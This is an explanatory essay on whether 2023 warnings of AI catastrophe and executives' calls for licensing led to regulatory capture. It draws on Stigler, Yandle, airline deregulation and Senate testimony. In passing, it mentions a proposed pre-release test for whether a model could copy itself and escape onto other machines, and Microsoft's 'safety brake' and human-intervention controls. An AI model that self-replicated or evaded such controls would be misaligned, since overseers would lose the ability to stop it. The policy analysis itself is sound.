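# Did AI Risk Warnings Lead to Regulatory Capture? The 2023 Prediction and What Was Enacted

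## Regulatory capture, licensing and the AI companies in 2023

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists developed the idea in the twentieth century to explain why the agencies overseeing railways, trucks and airlines so often seemed to shield those businesses from competition. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies warned that the technology could end in catastrophe and asked governments for rules. A number of investors and researchers replied that these warnings would lead to capture, through licensing laws that only the largest companies could satisfy.

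### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation operates mainly for that industry's benefit. Many economists of the 1960s had instead seen regulation as the state correcting market failures on the public's behalf.

Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry may want four favours from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. Stigler thought industries usually prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms until little remains for each. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion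 a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

Politicians, who supply regulation, need votes and money. A voter who loses a few dollars to an oil quota has little reason to study it, while an industry that gains a fortune from it has a strong incentive to organise, contribute to campaigns and reward the politicians who helped. Stigler therefore hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Licences suit this purpose well because working without one is a criminal offence.

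Stigler's evidence was thin. He looked at when American states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, expecting states to act earlier where an occupation was larger and more urban. He conceded that the results were not robust, and more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the same pattern would appear if states had simply licensed occupations where customers most needed protection. They add that industries have fought a great deal of consumer and environmental regulation, often without success, which weakens his claim that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler also assumed, without showing it, that what helps an industry must hurt the public. A rule can do some good for both, which matters a lot for AI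 because a company might profit from a safety rule that is still worth having.

Stigler also thought that big firms do not always win, because small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators and tend to get more out of politics than their market share would suggest. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Legislators like to write exemptions for small companies, so anyone who predicts that regulation will crush them has to take this into account.

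### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler wrote little about people who want a rule for honest reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) included them in its account of regulation. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency. In 1976 he had joined a government council that reviewed costly proposed regulations. He expected industry to support him, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

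He illustrated it with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws out of religious conviction. Bootleggers support them because customers who want a drink on Sunday then have to buy from bootleggers. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer, and the public hears only the moral argument.

The presence of a bootlegger does not make the Baptist insincere or drink harmless. Yandle offered a reason to read the details of a popular rule and ask who profits from its particular form. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

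In AI, the Baptists are researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that could afford a licence when their rivals could not. One person can be both, since an executive may honestly fear the technology and also stand to gain from a rule that slows the companies behind his own. Yandle's theory gives no way to separate those motives, so the useful evidence is what companies asked for, what they opposed, and what the resulting rules did.

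### Forty years of airline licensing

American air travel shows how far entry control can go. From 1938 an airline needed a federal board, soon known as the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), to certify its interstate passenger routes and approve its fares. Sixteen existing national carriers, the "trunk" airlines, received their certificates automatically. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014), an economic history of the regime, describes how the industry itself succeeded in establishing this protective system at a time when many executives and officials had lost faith in competition.

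The board had a duty to prevent "destructive competition", and it interpreted this so strictly that no new trunk airline entered after 1938, although traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year until 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, a think-tank paper written while the system was still in force, counted 79 airlines that had applied for trunk status since 1950. Mergers reduced the sixteen original trunk airlines to eleven. The board admitted some smaller "local service" carriers after the Second World War but largely confined them to feeder routes, and by 1978 they still flew less than a tenth of domestic passenger traffic. In 1958, 23 of the hundred busiest city pairs were effectively monopolies and another 57 were effectively duopolies.

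Passengers paid higher fares as a result. Airlines that flew only within California were outside the board's control, so economists could compare their fares with those of regulated airlines. In the mid-1960s the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 on the same type of aircraft between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), a report by the government's auditors at the GAO, estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52 percent higher than less regulated airlines would have charged, which cost travellers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The GAO described these figures as an indication of magnitude and noted that cheaper flights would also have been more crowded.

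The airlines' gains from regulation are less obvious. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, found it strange that an industry with protection from entry, fares up to twice the unregulated level and fast growth did not earn consistently high profits. Borenstein and Rose explain that because the airlines could not compete on price, they competed on convenience, adding flights until planes flew more than half empty by the early 1970s. The higher fares paid for empty seats, and perhaps partly for wages. So rules that keep newcomers out can hurt the public without making the protected firms especially rich, and low profits don't prove that there is no barrier.

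In 1978 Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares. Carrigan and Coglianese count this, along with the deregulation of trucking and telecommunications, among the facts that Stigler's theory explains poorly, because if regulation belongs to the industry, it is hard to see how the industry lost it.

Congress removed the economic licence for airlines, which was meant to limit the number of competitors. It kept the safety licence, which also cost money but which anyone could earn by meeting a technical standard. The Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft, pilots and mechanics, as it does now, and new airlines entered quickly after 1978 under those safety rules. The 2023 argument was about whether an AI licence presented as a safety standard would become a way to limit competition.

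### Capture by strict rules and capture by weak ones

The airline case is an example of entry-barrier capture, in which established firms can afford to comply with strict rules and newcomers cannot. This happens partly because a rule that applies equally to every firm can still take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs any developer $1 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 20 percent for a start-up with sales of $5 million.

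In weak-rule capture, by contrast, the industry gets lax rules, rules it drafted itself or no rules at all, and the public goes without protection it should have had. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024 and found that most worried about this form of capture. The interviewees mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties shifted from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models, and reliance on self-regulation. Most did not think that American AI policy was captured at that point. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the findings reflect only informed outside opinion.

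Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that industry influence brought about. By this definition, a bad law that companies did not influence isn't capture, and neither is heavy lobbying that changes nothing or improves a law. They add that some of the people who allege capture have commercial interests of their own. This is a fair point, because a firm that would have to buy a licence has as much reason to oppose licensing as its larger rival has to support it.

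If entry-barrier capture is under way, we would expect the incumbents (in this debate chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) to push for demanding rules while smaller firms resist. If weak-rule capture is under way, we would expect the incumbents to push to dilute or delay those rules. A company can do one in public and the other in private, or switch as its market position changes.

### Licensing, disclosure, liability and other terms

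Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. The government can keep a product off the market by refusing permission or delaying it for a long time, which is why licensing was central to the 2023 prediction. A transparency law is milder because it requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get approval first. Either kind of law can also involve independent evaluators, who test developers' models or audit their safety practices.

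Under liability law, someone who has been harmed can sue, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) prefers liability to new statutes for new technologies generally. Dickinson argues that the best-organised companies shape any statute aimed at a specific technology, so that it ends up entrenching them, whereas the ordinary law of injury, fraud and contract already exists and applies to everybody. But lawsuits come only after the harm. They can compensate the victims of a faulty product, but they offer little against the kind of disaster that the 2023 warnings described, after which there might be no one left to sue or damages far beyond any company's means.

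Laws of any of these types have to say whom they cover, and AI laws often do so with a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach that number. Legislators like the measure because a developer knows the number before anyone has tested the model, and because only very well-funded projects come near the threshold. Companies can also lobby to change the threshold, and one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the one in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. If a threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, it will come to cover smaller firms.

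The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. Most of the best-known commercial systems are closed. Users send requests to the company's servers, and the company can monitor those requests or switch the service off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A licence that obliges developers to control what users do with a model after release would therefore be close to a ban on open weights, even if that was not the intention.

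Federal preemption is the power of US federal law to override state law. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. Full preemption overrides those laws too, which raises concerns about entry barriers if a demanding national licence replaces them and about weak rules if nothing does.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI, backed mainly by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Built on a large language model, it was among the fastest-growing consumer products on record within a few months. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Google, whose researchers had invented much of the underlying technology, rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, launched its own model, Claude. Meta instead gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA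 models, which soon leaked onto the public internet.

The warnings came from both inside and outside this group. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks these systems are built on, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

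Congress had its own reasons to pay attention. Its members could try ChatGPT for themselves, unlike most technologies that come before a committee, and constituents were asking about jobs, fraud and faked images. Many legislators in both parties also felt that they had let social media grow without rules and did not want to do the same with AI. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government should license the most powerful models, its members were already inclined to act. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, by the count that Dickinson cites. The number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, Wei and colleagues report.

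On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the statement that most shaped the debate. It states in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of that award, did not sign. In Yandle's terms, the Baptists and the possible bootleggers had signed the same statement, though it proposed no licensing or law.

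## The prediction and the steps it depends on

A week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) gave the capture prediction its best-known form. Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, thought the alarm about AI was a moral panic. He used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to explain who would profit from the alarm. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and from open-weight models, which most people then called open source.

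Yandle had said that a rule does well when it serves both groups. Andreessen went further and claimed that the bootleggers win, so that even Baptists who are right about the danger end up providing cover for a cartel. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He pointed out that those banks are now much larger. But he didn't estimate how large they would have become without the Act, and some of the growth came from emergency mergers in 2008. The example shows that the reform failed to shrink the banks, but not that it helped them grow.

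He was also vague about how an AI cartel would form. In a podcast interview that July, which Fortune (2023) covered, he said the barrier was compliance work that only a company with fleets of lawyers could manage. His firm declined to tell the magazine which companies he meant. He named no bill and gave no date, although he said capture was happening "right now".

Andreessen ended his essay by saying that he and his firm, a16z, were thrilled to back as many AI builders as they could. Venture capital firms make money when young companies grow large, so a rule that stopped that growth would cost a16z directly. Yet he told readers to discount what AI safety researchers say because they are "paid to be doomers". In marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen never examined his own motives, though he would get richer if AI succeeded. The firm has since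 built its own lobbying operation, which a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* presents as a defence of new companies against entrenched ones.

Andreessen also objected to much more than licensing. He wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. The manifesto he published in October listed "tech ethics" as an enemy (Axios, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, 2023). Someone who opposes nearly all regulation of AI will oppose licensing whether or not it leads to capture. If the dangers are real, the outcome he preferred would itself be close to weak-rule capture, and AI investors would be among those who gain.

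### Howard, Gurley, LeCun and Ng

Jeremy Howard (2023), a teacher and programmer, gave the most careful account of the mechanism. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published on 10 July, argued against the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* and the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. He noted that many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations that investors in those companies had funded.

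Howard argued that a large AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models therefore has to deny the public direct access and allow use only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies keep the full model and can use it to build a better one, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Under the white paper's licensing idea, a newcomer would also need permission before developing a model as good as the best in existence. Howard called this an "extremely strong path to regulatory capture" because an unelected board would decide who could build the technology. He preferred rules on risky uses, with disclosure whenever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

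Howard's essay is in tension with itself, because he also argued that controls on development could not work. Thieves can copy a model's weights, any of the world's two thousand largest companies could afford the $100 million or so that training cost, and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model together. If so, a licence would not keep rivals out for long. Howard's partial answer was that companies with secret models still could not lawfully offer them to the public, so the licence would protect the market even if it failed to contain the technology. Andreessen's claim that AI was like air and would be everywhere raises the same difficulty.

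Howard's stake was smaller than Andreessen's. He co-founded fast.ai, which offers free courses and software for people who want to build models themselves, and at the end of 2023 he co-founded an AI company, Answer.AI. Both organizations depend on public access to good models.

In September Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave a talk in Los Angeles called "2,851 Miles", after the distance from Silicon Valley to Washington. Mollman (2023) described Gurley leading the audience in a shout of "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. Gurley quoted Stigler's remark that industries acquire their regulation, and then described Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment whose equipment would have let cities offer free wireless internet. Verizon and Comcast lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for bills to protect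 their business, and similar rules spread to other states.

On AI, Gurley showed a headline about Altman's Senate testimony and said that incumbents were spreading "a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was their biggest threat. This was a claim about what companies were already telling officials, which anyone with access to those meetings could in principle check. Altman's public words were less hostile than Gurley implied. He had told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things."

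The Tropos story is good evidence that incumbents can obtain laws against a rival. It is weaker evidence about AI, since Gurley mentioned no "Baptists" (sincere supporters of regulation) in Pennsylvania and no fear of disaster for the companies to exploit. Mollman also pointed out that venture capitalists may profit when start-ups can challenge the leaders. Steve Blank (2023) wrote in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* that Gurley's praise of distance from Washington was bad advice for start-ups entering regulated markets.

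At the end of October, days before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" in a post on X, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. If the fear campaigns succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would inevitably control AI, and regulation would wipe out open-source models. He also thought that the independent scientists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell were giving the corporate lobbyists ammunition, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

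LeCun offered two motives that are hard to reconcile. One was a plan to control the market. The other, which appears in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, was a "superiority complex" that made the leading companies believe nobody else could be trusted with AI. Someone acting on the second motive would be sincere, even if arrogant and wrong.

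Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said that governments should start discussing dangerous AI before it arrived. He also listed the spread of powerful systems to bad actors among his worries. Acting on that worry could restrict open models, whatever his motive.

Meta had an obvious interest here too. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its Llama models to become a standard platform, as Google's Android did for phones, and then earn money from services built on it. It added that LeCun was eminent enough to work wherever he liked and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. Meta is also a problem for the simplest version of the prediction, because a company's business model matters as well as its size. Meta could afford compliance as easily as Google could, but a licence that restricted open weights would have damaged its strategy, and LeCun, its chief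 scientist, campaigned against one.

Andrew Ng, who had taught Altman at Stanford, put the theory most bluntly. He had co-founded Google Brain and been chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* that Business Insider summarised, he said that some large technology companies, which he did not name, would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for damaging legislation. He named licensing as the likely result, and SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him on "burdensome licensing requirements". Ng too had reasons to want a market with many builders, since he had co-founded the online-course business Coursera, founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI, and ran a fund that starts AI companies.

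None of the five gave a date by which licensing would arrive, so no missed deadline can prove the prediction wrong. LeCun and Howard said a few companies would take control if the campaign succeeded or if governments licensed models. Those claims go untested if governments never license anything. Gurley and Ng described present motives and lobbying, which the companies' behaviour could confirm even if no law passed. A failure to enact licensing would count most against Andreessen's general rule that bootleggers win.

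### The leaked Google memo

Critics had evidence of a motive before Altman testified. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published on 4 May 2023, reproduced an internal Google document that an anonymous person had shared online. A "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term, is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that he had circulated the document inside the company in early April.

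Sernau's argument was about cost. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March, hobbyists and academics began adapting the model with low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. An update could cost about $100. Vicuna, a chatbot from a group of universities, cost $300 to train. Its makers reported results close to Google's Bard, though Sernau called their evaluation method suspect. More than half the time, users testing Koala, another open model, preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau asked who would pay for a Google product with usage restrictions if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

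The memo never mentions regulation, though it does suggest that Google had a reason to want its free competitors regulated. Sernau recommended that Google cooperate with open-source developers and publish the weights of some small models, which is roughly the opposite of what the prediction requires. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with him and presented the memo as one employee's opinion. Hassabis later said he thought it was genuine but rejected its conclusions. The cheap models also relied on LLaMA, so Meta had already paid for the expensive part of developing them.

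In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why the company had stopped being open. Mollman quotes him as saying that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be a bad idea, but also that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was talking about OpenAI's own secrecy, and a company that hides its work from rivals isn't necessarily asking the state to stop them. Still, the remark shows that one senior executive had both commercial and safety reasons in mind.

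### How a fixed cost keeps newcomers out

The economics behind the prediction fit in one line. Suppose that π is the profit a newcomer expects before paying for development and compliance, K is the cost of developing its model, and F is a fixed compliance cost, such as audits and lawyers, that does not depend on sales. The newcomer enters only if

π > K + F

or, put another way, if F is smaller than π − K.

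An illustrative newcomer has π of $30 million and K of $20 million. It enters if F is $5 million, because it still expects to make $5 million, but stays out if F is $15 million, because it would lose $5 million. For an incumbent with revenue of $10 billion, those values of F equal 0.05 percent and 0.15 percent of revenue.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the newcomer's $30 million would come entirely out of one incumbent's profit. If F is $15 million, the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent pays $15 million to keep $30 million, so it is $15 million better off than with no rule. If F is $5 million, the newcomer still enters, and the incumbent pays for compliance and loses the $30 million. The incumbent therefore gains only when F is high enough to block entry (above $10 million) but lower than the profit it protects (below $30 million). A company that wants a barrier should support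 rules expensive enough to keep newcomers out and oppose cheaper ones.

The gain also shrinks when several incumbents share it. If four companies would each have lost a quarter of that $30 million, blocking one newcomer saves each company $7.5 million, so a rule with F of $15 million pays off for them only if it keeps out at least three newcomers. Incumbents may find it cheaper to have no rule.

Under a licensing system, a newcomer also risks refusal. If it must pay F to apply, and spends K only after approval, it applies when the chance of approval multiplied by π − K is greater than F. If F is $5 million and π − K is $10 million, the chance of approval must be above 50%. A cheap licence that officials often refuse can therefore deter as many firms as an expensive one that they always grant. A transparency law has no approval stage, so only its compliance cost matters.

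If Sernau was right in the Google memo that K was collapsing, a newcomer would need far less money to enter, and F might become the main remaining barrier. Volunteers who publish weights for free have a π close to zero, so even a small F could stop them if a rule covered them. An F of $5 million is more than 16,000 times what Vicuna cost to train.

The effect is weaker at the top of the market. Howard put the cost of a leading model at around $100 million, and an investor prepared to risk that much would probably risk another $15 million. F can also differ between developers. A compute threshold can set it at zero for small developers, much as the oil quotas favoured small refineries, so that the rule burdens only the incumbents.

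### Five steps and how to test them

For the prediction to come true as its proponents described it, five things have to happen.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents spread warnings of catastrophe | Executives issue the warnings or pay others to, especially when rivals are catching up | The warnings come mainly from people with nothing to sell, or executives play down the danger once rules are near |
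| They ask for licensing | Testimony or policy papers that call for government permission to train or release models | Companies ask only for disclosure or voluntary testing |
| They lobby for it | Letters, draft text or money in support of licensing bills | Their lobbyists oppose or dilute bills containing what executives requested in public |
| Governments enact it | A law in force that forbids training or release without permission | Laws that require only reports and safety plans, or no laws |
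| Rivals and open models are shut out | Developers abandon or delay models because of the rule, and few new firms appear | New firms reach the front rank and open models keep improving |

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). The critics rarely separated the steps, and evidence for the first two was often treated as evidence for all five.

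Lobbying is better evidence of a company's motives than its warnings are, because lobbying costs money. If an executive calls for a licence at a hearing and the company's lobbyists then oppose every bill that would require one, the simplest reading is that the company did not want the licence.

The test of whether the predicted rules were enacted needs to be strict, because proponents have sometimes used a loose one. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but not to get permission. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner at a16z, nevertheless called parts of it, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview with Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). If reporting counts, almost any rule on AI would confirm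 the prediction. A better test is whether a developer can lawfully train and release its model without an official's approval. A law may in effect require approval without using the word "licence", for example if it lets a regulator block a release.

Evidence that a rule has shut out rivals is the hardest to interpret, because training costs can also drive companies away. A market with five leading developers might have had only five without the rule. The closest AI equivalent of the California airline comparison would be to compare developers just above and below a legal threshold, or places with and without a given law. It would also be evidence if firms moved or dropped a model and cited the rule as their reason, though companies have an interest in blaming regulation for their own failures.

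Some of the steps can also happen without the others. Legislators might license AI on their own initiative, which could hurt rivals without any capture. Or incumbents might push hard for licensing and lose. Critics who predicted capture could then say that their warnings had prevented it, and sometimes they would be right. The way to check is to look at which side the incumbents were on when a licensing proposal failed. If OpenAI or Google was still fighting for it, the critics can claim some credit for the defeat. If the incumbents were also fighting against it, the critics' warnings were not needed to stop them.

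## Requests for licensing and what became of them

Sam Altman made the best-known request for AI licensing on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

### Altman's agency

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass set tests, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other machines. Independent experts would audit the results, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges.

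Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked where the line for licensing would fall. Altman said the easiest option was a compute threshold, which could move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, and when Ossoff pressed him he named models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He had already told the hearing that the power of AI models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns for the next year's election, so a licence based on that ability would have covered GPT-4's immediate successors. But he had also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time, only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. That standard might have covered nothing for years.

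His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was vaguer, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. Registering a model only notifies the government, so a registration law would fail the strict test of licensing. Altman also wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to write and update the safety standards, and OpenAI would presumably have been one of them. When Kennedy asked whether he was qualified to run the agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of people who were qualified. Letting an industry help choose its regulators makes capture easier, whatever the industry's motives.

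Altman anticipated the objection. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and he listed among the dangers any burden that a company like his could carry but a smaller one could not. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and also supported licensing, then named "regulatory capture" as another danger. The objection was therefore in the Senate record three weeks before Andreessen published his essay. Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that companies and open-source projects should be able to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

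In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studies the six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach treats Altman's concern for small firms as rhetoric that borrows the appeal of the American dream, and points out that the large companies buy AI start-ups, or hire away their founders when they can't buy them. Technology companies were well represented at the hearings, with ten industry representatives among sixteen participants by Leach's count. The paper elsewhere gives 21 witnesses, but ten would still be about half.

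Whether or not Altman was sincere, the exemption he proposed would have spared firms far behind OpenAI the fixed cost of compliance. It would not have helped a firm about to catch up, which is the rival an incumbent has most reason to fear, and the licensing requirement would eventually have applied to any open-weight model that reached the frontier. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology, Altman replied that there were benefits as well as dangers, because the authorities would have fewer developers to watch, though consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. His answer is consistent with both a sincere concern for safety and a wish to limit competition.

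IBM, the other company testifying, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI through existing agencies. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, told an incredulous Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. When he pressed her on licences, she said some tools might "potentially" need one. IBM sold AI to businesses and had no popular chatbot, so rules on uses would have fallen partly on its customers. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and fellow senators Durbin, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

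### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed a more detailed plan. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. Developers would have to know their customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Licensing was only part of the plan, which GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* summarised in five points. Microsoft also proposed very light rules, such as having companies that sell critical AI systems to the government simply attest that they followed the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

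Microsoft's blueprint, *Governing AI*, explained how a data-centre licence would work for AI that controls electricity grids, water systems or traffic. The government would first define which systems were dangerous enough to be covered. Developers would build in a "safety brake" that could disengage the system, and operators would test it regularly. The system could then run only in licensed data centres, whose owners would have to provide a second means of human intervention in case the brake failed. Microsoft added that the owner need not be a giant cloud company like itself, since a power company could build its own facility and qualify.

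Microsoft already had data centres of the kind that would need a licence. It had built OpenAI a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and it rented computing power to many other companies, so licensing data centres would suit it. Start-ups that rented from Microsoft could share the cost of its licence through their bills, so the rule might not keep them out of the market, but it would tie them more closely to the big cloud providers. Volunteers who pooled their gaming computers to train a model, as Jeremy Howard imagined, would have had no obvious way to comply.

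### Amodei's tests

On 25 July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two to three years AI could let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. Amodei (2023) reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that Anthropic had studied the question for six months with biosecurity experts and found that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated his forecast from those early signs. Outsiders could not check it because he gave only a coarse summary of the study in public.

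Amodei asked for a "testing and auditing regime" like those for cars and aircraft, with checks at intervals during training and a battery of tests before release, though he did not ask for a licence by name. Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House to do this kind of testing voluntarily. Amodei wanted Congress to make the tests mandatory and to forbid the release of any model that failed. That is licensing by the strict test if an official body decides which models pass. His proposal went beyond Altman's in one respect, because Amodei spoke of mandating the tests "for all models" and offered no exemption for small firms. He also warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if those became powerful enough.

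Amodei suggested NIST as the overseer. NIST writes standards and has little experience of policing companies, so it would have needed new powers or a partner that had them. Amodei admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage. He also told legislators, as few chief executives do, that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and that this might be necessary. A slowdown would have affected Anthropic too, since it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. But a company that had made safety its selling point could expect to pass the tests sooner than most, and Amodei hoped that companies would race to pass them first.

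### The white paper

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper Howard criticised, came out earlier that July. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, led its roughly two dozen authors. Several worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and one, Eric Horvitz, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Others came from universities and think tanks. Not every author endorsed every claim, according to a note in the paper.

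The group proposed that experts should set safety standards for the most capable models, that developers should register with and report to the government, and that compliance should be enforced, for example through licensing or by a regulator with the power to fine companies. They suggested that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the findings to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. The group thought that licences could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023, and reserved them for models that posed a severe risk to public safety when weaker measures looked inadequate.

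Howard was right that company employees had helped write a case for licensing, though the case was conditional. The dispute is partly about what happens after a government sets up registration, standards and a supervisory body. These are most of what a licensing agency needs, and a regulator that has them can start to require permission with one more change in the law. Supporters consider this prudent preparation, while people who fear capture think incumbents would be well placed to steer such an institution.

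### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. The senators were evidently aware of concerns about regulatory capture, because they wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against it. They also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and companies to disclose more about their models.

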